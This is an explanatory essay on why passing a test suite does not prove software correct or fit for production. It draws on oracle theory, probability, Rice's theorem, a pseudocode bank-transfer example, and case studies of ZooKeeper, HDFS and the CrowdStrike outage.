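# Why passing tests does not show that software is fit for production

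## What does it mean to use a test suite as an oracle?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as people want. Since the early 2000s the software industry has automated much of this work with tests, which are small programs that run the real program and check its results. Many organisations also use the results to decide whether a change to their software may reach users. The tests then serve as an oracle, the technical name for any means of deciding whether a program's behaviour on a given input is right. An oracle can be wrong, and software that passes every test may still lose customers' money or show their data to strangers.

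### From one test to a decision to ship

A program consists largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and usually return a result. The simplest kind of test, an example-based test, calls a function with one chosen input and compares the result with an answer the programmer already knows. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, gives the example of a calculator test that subtracts 5 from 2 and compares the result with −3. If the two differ, the test fails. A test suite is the collection of automated tests that a program must pass before its owners accept a change. The suite for Google Web Server, which answers Google's search queries, has tens of thousands of tests.

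That program also shows why engineers came to trust test suites. Bender recounts that in 2005 its releases had become so unreliable that at one point more than 80% of them contained bugs that affected users, and engineers had to roll them back. The team's technical lead then required tests with every change. Within a year, emergency releases fell by half, even though the number of changes reached a record every quarter. This is a before-and-after account from one team, with no comparison group, but luck is an unlikely explanation for such a large drop while the number of changes was growing.

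Continuous integration links passing tests to the decision to release. Programmers combine their work often, and a server builds and tests the result each time. Tannenbaum, in *Continuous Integration*, another chapter of the same book, writes that Google's server marks a change "green" if it passes all relevant tests, and that most teams there assemble their release candidates (the versions they may send to users) only from green code. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, a team can set a similar requirement by protecting the main copy of its program. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, each required check must then have the status successful, skipped or neutral before anyone can change that copy, so a skipped check allows the change just as a passed one does.

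A "green" result may cover only some of the tests. Google's teams mostly run only fast, reliable tests before a change goes in, because engineers would lose too much time waiting for all of them. Slower tests run afterwards, and larger ones run on the release candidate, often with some manual checking. Two changes can also pass separately and fail together, which Tannenbaum says happens on most days at Google's scale. A careful organisation therefore checks changes at several stages, and at each automated stage a change generally moves forward if no test fails.

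### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to 1978 work by the computer scientist William Howden. Howden's fuller account of 1981, which the testing consultant Michael Bolton quotes on the blog DevelopSense, describes the oracle as an external mechanism for checking whether a program's output is correct. It could be a table of answers, a hand calculation, a simulation or even an informal description of the design.

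In the early 1980s another computer scientist, Elaine Weyuker, examined the assumption that such a mechanism exists. For some programs it does not, or using it would take an unreasonable amount of time. People often write a program because they do not know the answer. Weyuker pointed out that a tester can often recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one. DevelopSense gives the example of a cosine function that returns 4.2, which a tester can reject because a cosine always lies between −1 and 1. Weyuker also described the pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same task, so that a tester can compare the two outputs and investigate any difference.

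The difficulty that Weyuker examined is now called the oracle problem: for every input somebody, or something, must know the right answer. Barr and colleagues observe that researchers have worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with much success, and that none of those advances helps to decide whether the resulting outputs are right. Their survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the answer comes from:

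| Source of the answer | Publications |
|---|---|
| A formal specification, meaning a precise statement of what the program must and must not do | 317 |
| Other evidence, such as the behaviour of an earlier version or the program's documentation | 245 |
| Faults that are wrong in almost any program, such as a crash | 76 |
| No automatic source, so that the research tries to reduce the work left to people | 56 |

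Most testing in industry, they add, has no formal specification to draw on, and the final source of answers is a person.

The easiest way to deal with the oracle problem is an example-based test, in which a person works out the answer for one input and writes it into the test. Someone worked out the −3 in the calculator test, and if they had got it wrong, the test would reject a working calculator. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, recalls learning the subject this way, with the expected result as the oracle.

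A team that uses a test suite as an oracle relies on a few expected answers to judge the whole program, although each answer settles only one case. Nobody could write down all the answers. Even multiplying two 32-bit numbers allows 2⁶⁴ inputs, about 18 billion billion, according to an MIT course reading.

### Accepting bad code and rejecting good code

An oracle can err in two directions, and Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give each a definition. Their scheme starts from an ideal specification *s*, which stands for what the software truly ought to do, whether or not any document describes it properly. For a program *p* and a test *t*, write *o(t, p)* for "the oracle passes *p* on *t*" and *corr(t, p, s)* for "*p* really does what *s* demands on *t*". Then:

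- An oracle is sound if *o(t, p)* implies *corr(t, p, s)*: whatever it passes is right.
- An oracle is complete if *corr(t, p, s)* implies *o(t, p)*: whatever is right, it passes.

An oracle that lacks completeness rejects good code. Staats and colleagues describe a test that expects exactly 1⅓ from a program that returns 1.3334, which is accurate enough for its users. Bender describes the same problem on a larger scale with "brittle" tests, where an engineer changes five lines and dozens of unrelated tests fail. This is annoying and wastes time, but engineers notice the problem because they investigate failing tests.

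An unsound oracle accepts bad code, and then nobody has a reason to look for the fault. Staats and colleagues write that oracles in practice are rarely sound, since an oracle may observe only some of a program's outputs and stored data and will miss any fault that shows up only in the rest. Completeness alone is worth little, because an oracle that passed every program on every test would be complete.

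These definitions judge one test at a time. A team that releases software when its tests pass goes further and infers that *p* is correct because it passed every test in the suite. That inference can be wrong if *p* misbehaves on an input that no test uses, or if it misbehaves on a tested input in a way that the test does not check. Both cases lead to wrong acceptance, which is why passing tests does not show that software is fit for production. Wrong rejection is a separate problem with its own remedies.

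Bolton would object to the word "right" altogether. On DevelopSense, Bolton argues that an oracle can only be a way to recognise a problem, and that no number of passing tests proves that software is correct. On this view, a passing suite means only that nobody has yet recognised a problem using these tests. That seems the better account of the logic, but the gate on the main copy of the code still works as if Howden's account were true, because it has to produce a yes or a no.

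### A transfer between two accounts

In an invented example of this gap, a bank service has a function `transfer(from, to, amount)` that moves money between accounts. The notation below is simplified, and the text after each `#` is a comment.

```
function transfer(from, to, amount):
    payer = find_account(from)
    payee = find_account(to)
    if payer is none or payee is none:  return "unknown account"
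    if amount <= 0:                     return "invalid amount"
    if payer.balance < amount:          return "insufficient funds"
    change_balance(from, -amount)       # the debit: take the money out
    change_balance(to, +amount)         # the credit: pay it in
    return "ok"
```

function find_account(id):
    for each account in all_accounts:   # look at the accounts one by one
        if account.id == id:  return account
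    return none
```

The function looks up both accounts, refuses the transfer in three situations, and otherwise subtracts the amount from one balance and adds it to the other. Its author has written four tests, and before each one the test system sets up two accounts, Anna's with 100 and Ben's with 20.

```
test normal transfer:
    expect transfer("anna", "ben", 30) == "ok"
    expect balance("anna") == 70
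    expect balance("ben") == 50

test too little money:
    expect transfer("anna", "ben", 500) == "insufficient funds"
    expect balance("anna") == 100

test zero amount:
    expect transfer("anna", "ben", 0) == "invalid amount"

test unknown account:
    expect transfer("anna", "zoe", 30) == "unknown account"
```

All four tests pass. They are sensible, and a reviewer would probably approve them, because they cover the ordinary case and each of the three refusals.

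### Correct, plausible and fit for production

Suppose the author had typed `amount == 0` instead of `amount <= 0`. The four tests would still pass, but a transfer of −50 from Anna to Ben would now go through, adding 50 to Anna's balance and taking 50 from Ben's. This version is plausible, meaning that it passes every available test, but it is not correct, because it mishandles an input that the tests leave out.

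*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined programs that repair other programs by trying out changes until the test suite passes. One of these, GenProg, was reported to have repaired 55 of 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported repairs gave right outputs even on the suite's own inputs, because some of the tests checked only that the program had ended without signalling an error. The other 18 bugs had plausible repairs, meaning ones that gave right outputs on those inputs, but the researchers found correct repairs for only 2 of them. Results from an automatic search over small changes do not carry over directly to code that people write with a purpose in mind, but they show that passing a test suite can be very different from being correct.

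Even correct code may be unfit for production, the live system on which real users depend. Correctness usually refers to functional behaviour, meaning what the program returns or changes for a given input. The international standard for software quality, as summarised in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, has nine characteristics, and functional suitability is only one of them. The discussion below focuses on four other properties, and the original `transfer`, with `<=`, falls short on all of them.

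A secure system lets people do only what they are entitled to do, even when someone tries to get round the rules. `transfer` receives no information about who is calling it, so it cannot stop Ben from moving Anna's money to his own account. Another part of the service may check ownership first, but the four tests pass whether or not it does.

Performance is how quickly a system works, and how much computing power and memory it uses, under its actual load. `find_account` checks accounts one by one, which takes no noticeable time with two accounts. With a million, a single transfer may have to read two million records. At a microsecond per record, the customer waits two seconds, and a busy bank has many customers waiting at once.

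Consistency means that stored data keep obeying their rules, called invariants, even when operations overlap or stop halfway. Here the invariant is that a transfer neither creates nor destroys money. The normal-transfer test checks this for one case, since 70 and 50 make the same total as 100 and 20. But no test stops the function between the debit and the credit. If the server crashed there, Anna would have 70, Ben would still have 20, and 30 would be missing.

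Observability is how well the people who run a service can tell from the outside what it is doing. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* lists the signals they rely on, which are logs (records of events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (a request's path through the system). A bank also needs an audit record, a lasting entry of who moved how much, when, and between which accounts. `transfer` writes none. If a stranger empties Anna's account, the function returns "ok", no alarm goes off, and the staff who take Anna's call have nothing to look up. Engineers call this a silent failure, a broken guarantee that produces no crash, error or alarm.

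Bolton makes the same point on DevelopSense with an imagined program. Its result is correct and the automated oracle passes it, but the program took 19 seconds to return the result and sent the user's name and password to a thief while it ran.

An oracle can check properties such as timing and security. Howden's 1981 account counted timing among the outputs a tester might examine, and Barr and colleagues include execution time, the state of a database and even the heat a machine gives off. Google advises its engineers to test everything they do not want to break, and Bender's examples include performance, security and the handling of failures. At Google, if another team's change passes all of a product's tests but still breaks the product, the product's own team has to repair it and add the missing test. The suite therefore defines the behaviour that other teams must preserve. Any other behaviour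 that users or operators depend on is untested surface, meaning that it could break without any test failing.

Some of that surface would be easy to cover for `transfer`. A fifth test could log in as Ben, try to move Anna's money and expect a refusal. It would take a few minutes to write, once someone had thought of it and given `transfer` a way to identify the caller. The crash between debit and credit is harder to test, because the test would have to stop the program at one exact moment and then inspect the state it left behind.

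## Why can a finite set of tests not settle whether a program is correct?

Even if the owners of `transfer` added tests for years, passing them all would not guarantee that the program was correct, largely because it has far more possible inputs than they could test. Probability can be used to estimate how much confidence a clean run justifies, and the theory of computation shows that no algorithm can choose tests that would establish correctness for every program.

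### A wrong program for every suite

A function that takes one 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Any suite that finishes sooner leaves some inputs out, and a wrong program can then get through. Let `right` be a correct version of the function, and let `c` be an input that no test uses:

```
function wrong(x):
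    if x == c:  return right(x) + 1     # c is an input that no test uses
    return right(x)
```

`wrong` differs from `right` only at the untested input `c`, so it passes the whole suite but is still incorrect. If someone adds a test for `c`, the same construction works with another untested input. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues make this point in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* about the standard task sets researchers use to compare AI systems, but it holds for any suite that does not cover every input.

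The claim is that every incomplete suite has some wrong program that passes it, not that one wrong program passes every suite. A test of `c` would expose `wrong`. The construction also doesn't show how common such programs are, because nobody would write `wrong` by accident. But programmers do write bugs that, like this one, appear only for certain inputs. Amrollahi and colleagues cite the binary search in Java's standard library, which looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle. It computed the middle position as `(lo + hi) / 2`, and in a very long list the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. The fault went undetected for nearly a decade because no test used a long enough list.

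In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

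People usually quote this remark without its condition, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra says that a tester who looks inside may be able to argue from the program's structure that if certain cases work, all the others must too, although this reasoning often grows so long that bugs remain.

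Some programs are small enough to test completely, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, and a computer can try them all in 72 minutes at a million a second. This shows whether the function is correct if the tester has a reliable way to check every answer and the result depends only on the input. The result of `transfer`, by contrast, depends on which accounts exist, their balances and whatever else the server is doing at that moment.

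### When a few tests could be enough

In the 1970s researchers looked for conditions under which a small test suite could replace testing every input. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that passing tests can show the absence of errors if the rule for choosing test sets is reliable and valid. A rule might be "include zero and one positive amount". It is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of those sets reveals it.

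Suppose a rule for choosing tests is both valid and reliable, and a program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program had an error, some set satisfying the rule would reveal it, because the rule is valid. The program would then fail every other such set too, because the rule is reliable. But the program passed one, so it has no error.

The faulty version of `transfer`, which checks for `amount == 0` instead of `amount <= 0`, shows how hard it is for a rule for choosing tests to be both reliable and valid. The rule "zero and one positive amount" is reliable because every such set passes, but it is not valid because no such set contains a negative amount, which is needed to reveal the bug. "Any three amounts" is valid because the three can include a negative one, but it is not reliable because they don't have to. "At least one negative amount" is both, but a tester would have to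 know about the bug already to be sure of that. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that their theorem is useful only where someone can show that a test is reliable.

### What a clean run of random tests is worth

A team that cannot be certain a program is correct might accept a low failure rate instead. Suppose a share *e* of the inputs a program receives triggers a bug, and a tester draws *k* inputs independently and at random. Each test misses the bug with probability 1 − *e*, so all *k* tests pass with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a bug that one input in 10,000 triggers. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the faulty program would pass all the tests about nine times out of ten.

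The same formula shows how many clean tests a team needs before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below *e*. A program with a rate of *e* or worse must have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − *e*)ᵏ ≤ 0.05, which gives *k* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *e*) is about −*e* when *e* is small, the answer is roughly 3/*e*.

| Failure rate *e* | Chance that 1,000 random tests all pass | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence in a lower rate |
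|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.905 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 | about 3 million |

The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so thirty thousand random tests support the same claim for a function with 2⁶⁴ inputs as for one with a million. But the upper bound on the failure rate never reaches zero, and a service that answers a million requests a day could still fail almost 100 times a day at a rate just under 1 in 10,000. Larger programs are also less likely to be entirely correct. Dijkstra noted that if each of *N* parts is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability about *p*ᴺ, which is only 37% for 1,000 parts and *p* = 0.999.

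### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers have traditionally required systems such as flight control to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to check the strictest case by running the system. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours means an average of 10¹⁰ hours before a failure. Testers would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for one failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli observe that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

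Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the wait. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. When they did this with data from an experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose each answer by a vote among the versions. This would help greatly if the versions failed independently, but in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same result weakens Weyuker's pseudo-oracle, because two separately written programs can give the same wrong answer.

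Butler and Finelli's expected testing time is shorter for systems that receive inputs infrequently. It falls to 1.32 years if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives about ten inputs a second, so its expected testing time does not fall.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior belief who has seen *t₀* hours without failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, which is more than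 100,000 years. A strong prior belief would shorten the testing, but the grounds for that belief would have to come from something other than the tests.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, the guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical failure rate because the committee behind them found no method of estimating one that it could trust. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 random tests without a failure could support a claim that software fails no more often than that.

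Faster computers have since moved the limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that engineers can now simulate far longer test runs, and that the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. They add that they never proposed one numerical limit for all software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Tests alone still cannot show that a complex system will run for a billion hours, and few test suites are designed to measure a failure rate.

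### Real tests are not random samples

The 3/*e* rule applies only if testers draw inputs at random and in the proportions that real users produce. Programmers mostly choose their tests by hand, which can work much better for a bug that somebody has thought of. A person testing `transfer` quickly thinks to try zero, while a random 64-bit amount would be zero on average once in 2⁶⁴ draws.

Handwritten tests are often worse than randomly chosen ones at finding bugs that nobody has thought of. A thousand handwritten tests may repeat a few ideas, and a programmer who forgot about negative amounts while writing the code will probably forget them again while writing the tests. A team also cannot convert a clean run of handwritten tests into a failure rate, so passing 30,000 of them does not justify claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even a properly random sample of tests measures reliability only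 for the pattern of use it was drawn from. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to predict one site's figure from another's.

### Why no tool can choose the right tests for every program

No tool can perfectly make up for the tests that people miss, because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property. The theorem applies to "returns the right answer for every input", but not to "contains fewer than 100 lines", which is a property of the program's text and is easy to check.

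Rice built on the halting problem: Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A small example connects this to testing. Here *M* stands for any program at all:

```
function check(n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has finished:  return 1
    return 0
```

Suppose the specification requires `check` to return 0 for every *n*. Each call ends because it runs *M* for only *n* steps, and `check` is correct exactly when *M* never finishes. If a tool could always produce a finite set of tests that reveals an error whenever there is one, a team could run those tests on `check` and learn whether *M* ever finishes. Turing showed that this is impossible in general. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no such tool can work for all programs.

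For every program, there is a finite set of tests that it passes only if it is correct. If the program is wrong, the set needs only one input on which the program fails, and if the program is correct, any set works. But it is hard to find such a set without already knowing whether the program is correct.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is correct, and such a proof is not limited to a finite set of inputs. The theorem also allows a tool that gives right answers for many programs and "don't know" for the rest. Testers can also restrict the kind of program they consider. Howden described classes of programs and errors for which it is enough to test different paths through the code. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* presents a method for testing control logic with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them,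 such as that of a ticket barrier.

Amrollahi and colleagues call undecidability the deepest argument against relying on tests, because better tests cannot overcome it. They are right that no universal recipe for better tests would overcome it, but Rice's theorem limits every automatic checker, not just testing. For most teams, the more pressing problem is still that they can run only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

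### Why software works anyway

These limits apply to all the software that people use every day without trouble. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) examined why software worked so well despite years of predictions of disaster from computer scientists. By crude estimates, professionally written programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, and software errors caused only about ten of the several thousand deaths that an analyst had linked to computers. That count is thirty years old and leaves out harms such as stolen money and lost data, but the predictions had clearly been too gloomy.

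Hoare argued that tests check the people and methods that produced the code. If a program passes a severe set of tests the first time, its programmers probably work carefully, and the parts that nobody tested are probably sound too. Passing is much weaker evidence if the team kept changing the code until the tests passed. Hoare therefore advised designing more tests than there is time to run and picking some at random at the last minute.

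Hoare also compared bugs to two kinds of mosquito, a vicious kind that bites at once and a gentle, more numerous kind that hardly ever bites. Programmers swat the first kind and live comfortably with the second. Littlewood and Strigini similarly explain that the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so programmers remove them first. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

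So a program can contain thousands of bugs and still serve its users well, provided that the bugs are in parts that users rarely reach. The arguments from finiteness, sampling and undecidability cannot show whether they are, because they treat all untested behaviour alike. A failure rate of once in 5,000 years also applies only to the kind of use that was measured, and an attacker looking for the failing input may find it in an afternoon. To explain why software that passes its tests fails in production, we need to know which kinds of behaviour test suites regularly leave out, and how much users and operators depend on them.

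## Why do tests written earlier miss behaviour that matters later?

A programmer who writes a test records what they know about a program that day: which functions it has, what data people send it and what its users rely on. The test then makes the same check for years, while all of these change. A suite can go out of date in three ways:

- The program gains a new guarantee, and nobody writes a test for it.
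- The program gains a new feature that breaks an old guarantee, but only when people combine it with other features in a way that no test does.
- The program stays the same, but the data it receives or the software around it changes.

### Adding refunds to the bank service

Suppose the bank that runs `transfer` decides to let customers take back a payment. Its programmers make `transfer` save a record of each payment, and they add this function:

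```
function refund(payment_id):
    p = find_payment(payment_id)
    if p is none:  return "unknown payment"
    change_balance(p.to, -p.amount)     # take the money back from the payee
    change_balance(p.from, +p.amount)   # return it to the payer
    return "ok"
```

They also write a test in which Anna pays Ben 30, asks for a refund and has 100 again. It passes, and so do the four old tests, because `transfer` still moves money as before.

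Now that the bank gives refunds, it must refund each payment at most once. `refund` does not check this, so if Anna asks for a refund twice, she gets back 60 for a payment of 30. Nobody could have tested for this before refunds existed, and the new test covers only a single request.

Refunds also allow a balance to fall below zero. Previously this was impossible because `transfer` refuses any payment larger than the payer's balance, which the "too little money" test checks. Suppose Anna pays Ben 30, which raises his balance from 20 to 50, and Ben then spends 40 in a shop. If Anna then gets a refund, Ben's balance falls from 10 to −20. The "too little money" test still passes because it calls only `transfer`.

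Even without refunds, the bank could have problems if it starts opening yen accounts, because all its balances have so far been in euros. If Anna sends 30 to a customer with a yen account, `transfer` takes 30 euros from her and pays in 30 yen, which is worth less than one euro. Nobody has changed `transfer`, and the tests still pass because they all use euro accounts.

A careful programmer might think of every case for a program with two features, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a twenty-first adds 20 pairs and 190 triples.

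These numbers include some unnecessary work, because most features do not affect each other and one test that uses five features covers ten pairs. But they leave out order and timing, which add more cases to test. For example, Anna's refund does harm only if Ben spends the money first.

### Silent failures in nine distributed systems

If test suites mainly missed new guarantees, most of the failures that get past them should involve recently added guarantees. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022) collected evidence on this in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*. They studied silent failures in nine widely used distributed systems (programs that run across many computers at once), including the databases Cassandra and MongoDB, the message system Kafka and the file system HDFS.

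Lou and colleagues started from 38,786 tickets in which users or developers had reported bugs in the systems' server software, leaving out minor and unresolved ones. They drew a random sample of 1,922 and found 747 that described possible failures in production, of which 268 were silent. The silent share ranged from 20% in MongoDB to 57% in the search system Elasticsearch, and averaged 39% across the nine systems. They then examined 109 of the silent failures in depth. This last selection was not random, because they preferred tickets with enough information.

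Developers had given 45% of the 109 failures one of the two highest priorities. In one of them, Kafka lost messages after confirming to the sender that it had stored them. The table lists the researchers' other findings.

| Finding | Share of the 109 failures |
|---|---|
| The broken guarantee appeared in the system's documentation, interface descriptions or settings | 87% |
| Some test already covered the broken guarantee | 73% |
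| The guarantee had existed since the first major stable release | 68% |
| The failure needed more than one type of condition at once | 41% |
| The system kept the guarantee at first and broke it later | 40% |
| The failure needed particular timing | 39% |
| Maintenance, such as an upgrade, helped to trigger the failure | 23% |
| The cause was a well-known type of bug, such as a memory error | 12% |

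Only 32% of the failures broke guarantees that developers had added after the first stable release, and some of those guarantees were probably years old too. The figures for old guarantees and for tested guarantees together imply that at least 41% of the failures broke a guarantee that was both old and tested. Missing tests for new guarantees therefore account for a minority of the silent failures in these systems. More often, an old guarantee that had a test broke in circumstances that the test did not create.

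The researchers did not count how many old and new guarantees each system had, so the study does not show that old guarantees are more likely to break than new ones. It is also unclear exactly what the 73% figure counts, because the paper's introduction gives the same number as the share of failures after which developers added a regression test (a test that checks that a fixed bug has not come back). The researchers do state separately that most of the failures broke guarantees that developers had tested before.

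Lou and colleagues give three reasons why old guarantees break. Developers rewrite working code, for example to make it faster, and introduce a bug. Developers also connect old code to new features, as when HDFS gained encrypted folders and its developers had to extend the code that copies files. Finally, some bugs are present from the start but have no effect until an unusual event occurs.

New expectations also go untested, especially those about how well a program works rather than whether it works. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines a project that develops a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code in a loop until it judges a task done. The project had more than 300 tests, but none measured how many programming tasks the agent solved or how much text it processed in doing so. Versions that were substantially worse in ways like these reached users.

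### One guarantee that kept breaking

The nine systems had a median of 1,309 test files, so their developers had not neglected testing. Even so, one guarantee in ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work, broke repeatedly. A program that connects to ZooKeeper opens a session and can create an "ephemeral node", a small record that ZooKeeper must delete once the session ends. Programs use these nodes to show others that they are running.

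In one production failure, a program reading messages from Kafka crashed, but its node remained. Other programs found the node and kept trying to connect to the crashed program. HDFS relies on the same kind of node to replace a main server that fails, so a leftover node could put a whole file system out of service.

ZooKeeper's developers had offered this guarantee since October 2008, and users were still reporting violations ten years later. Each of four tickets had a different cause:

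- ZooKeeper closed a session in two steps, first deleting its nodes and then removing the session. A request that arrived between the steps could create a new node, which nothing would delete.
- ZooKeeper updated its record of the last change it had processed before it updated the list of sessions. A copy of its data saved between the two updates could lack the end of a session, and a server that restored its state from that copy would keep the node.
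- One server failed while reading a message from another, and the code that handled the error did not reset the same record.
- Someone changed the clock on a server, and ZooKeeper used the clock to decide when sessions expired. This bug went undiscovered for six years.

The obvious test creates a node, ends the session and checks that the node is gone. It passes despite all four bugs because, in the test, no request arrives between the two steps, no server fails and the clock runs normally.

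After the first of these bugs, the developers made ZooKeeper mark a session as closing, so that it would refuse new nodes, and added a regression test. Nine months later another ticket reported leftover nodes. This time ZooKeeper was removing an expired session while another part of the program was still handling a request to create a node. The regression test did not catch this because the developers had written it to reproduce the bug they had just fixed, not to check in general that no node outlives its session. Lou and colleagues say this is common, and they built a tool that turns such tests into general checks on the live system.

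### Two tested features that no test combined

HDFS can take a snapshot, a read-only copy of a folder as it was at one moment. Anyone who opens a file in the snapshot should see the length the file had then. HDFS can also encrypt everything in a chosen folder, which it calls an encryption zone. In the bug with the ticket number HDFS-14514, snapshots of files in encrypted folders gave the wrong length, but only if all of these conditions held:

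1. An administrator had switched on a setting that includes open files in snapshots.
2. The folder was empty when the administrator made it an encryption zone.
3. A program kept a file in the folder open for writing.
4. The program added data to the file several times.
5. Someone took a snapshot.

A tester would be unlikely to try this sequence by chance. But HDFS already had a test that checked the length of files in snapshots, and other tests that created encryption zones. According to Lou and colleagues, developers could have exposed the bug by copying the single line that creates an encryption zone into the snapshot test. In more than half of the 109 failures, the test suite already created similar conditions but did not check the guarantee that broke under them.

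The systems reported no errors, so users had to notice the failures some other way. Users explained how in 34 of the tickets, and in each case they had seen a side effect. In 68% of these cases it was something odd in logs, files or the speed of other tasks, and in the rest it was a harmless error in another request. For example, Cassandra users saw markers for deleted data in a table from which they had never deleted anything. They stopped a migration in time and wrote that they "were quite lucky". The study could include only failures that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how many went unnoticed.

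### When the software around a program changes

Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of code that other people write and update. By a common convention, programs that use a library should still work after an update that changes only the second or third part of its version number, such as from 4.2 to 4.3. *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an update of this kind to a Java library for web communication. The update changed an `if` to a `while`, which made the code run forever on certain input. The library's own tests had not revealed the problem.

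Zhang and colleagues ran the old tests of 20 popular Java libraries on newer versions. They examined a random sample of 500 functions whose underlying code had changed but whose tests still passed. For 27.4% of these functions, they found that some input would have revealed a difference that the tests missed. Most of the other changes were harmless, such as reorganised code or bug fixes. An earlier study they cite looked at 126 functions whose changed behaviour had caused real problems, and existing tests could have detected the change in only 13.

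### The CrowdStrike failure

New data can have the same effect as a new library. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for attacks. Part of it, called the sensor, runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Between new versions of the sensor, the company sends it data files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how one such file caused crashes around the world:

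1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor gained a way to describe attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition listed 21 fields that a data file could match against activity on the computer, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. CrowdStrike ran 12 fixed automated test cases. All of them used a wildcard for the 21st field, which means that any value matches, so the sensor never needed the missing value. A stress test, which used a pattern that matched any value, also passed.
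3. In March and April the company sent out the first real data files of this kind. The Hacker News (2024) reports that these had the wildcard in the 21st field too, and they worked.
4. On 19 July the company sent out a file with a specific pattern in the 21st field. A program that checks such files before release accepted it, because that program assumed the sensor would supply 21 values.
5. The sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list of 20, and crashed Windows.

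CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) calls the result a "widespread outage". By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were online again.

Running the 12 test cases again on 19 July would not have helped. The sensor had not changed, so they would still have passed. The company also runs its own tests on every new version of the Windows sensor, including stress tests that deliberately introduce faults, and then puts it through Microsoft's certification tests. But the certification tests use the data files that exist at the time, and the harmful file came months later.

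The tests already had a gap in February. The mismatch existed then, and the definition listed the 21st field, so a test with a specific pattern in that field would have crashed the sensor before any customer had it. The gap began to matter in July. CrowdStrike has since added tests with a specific pattern for every field, and a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It also releases new files in stages, so that a faulty one reaches a few machines first.

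### What happens when coding agents extend their own code

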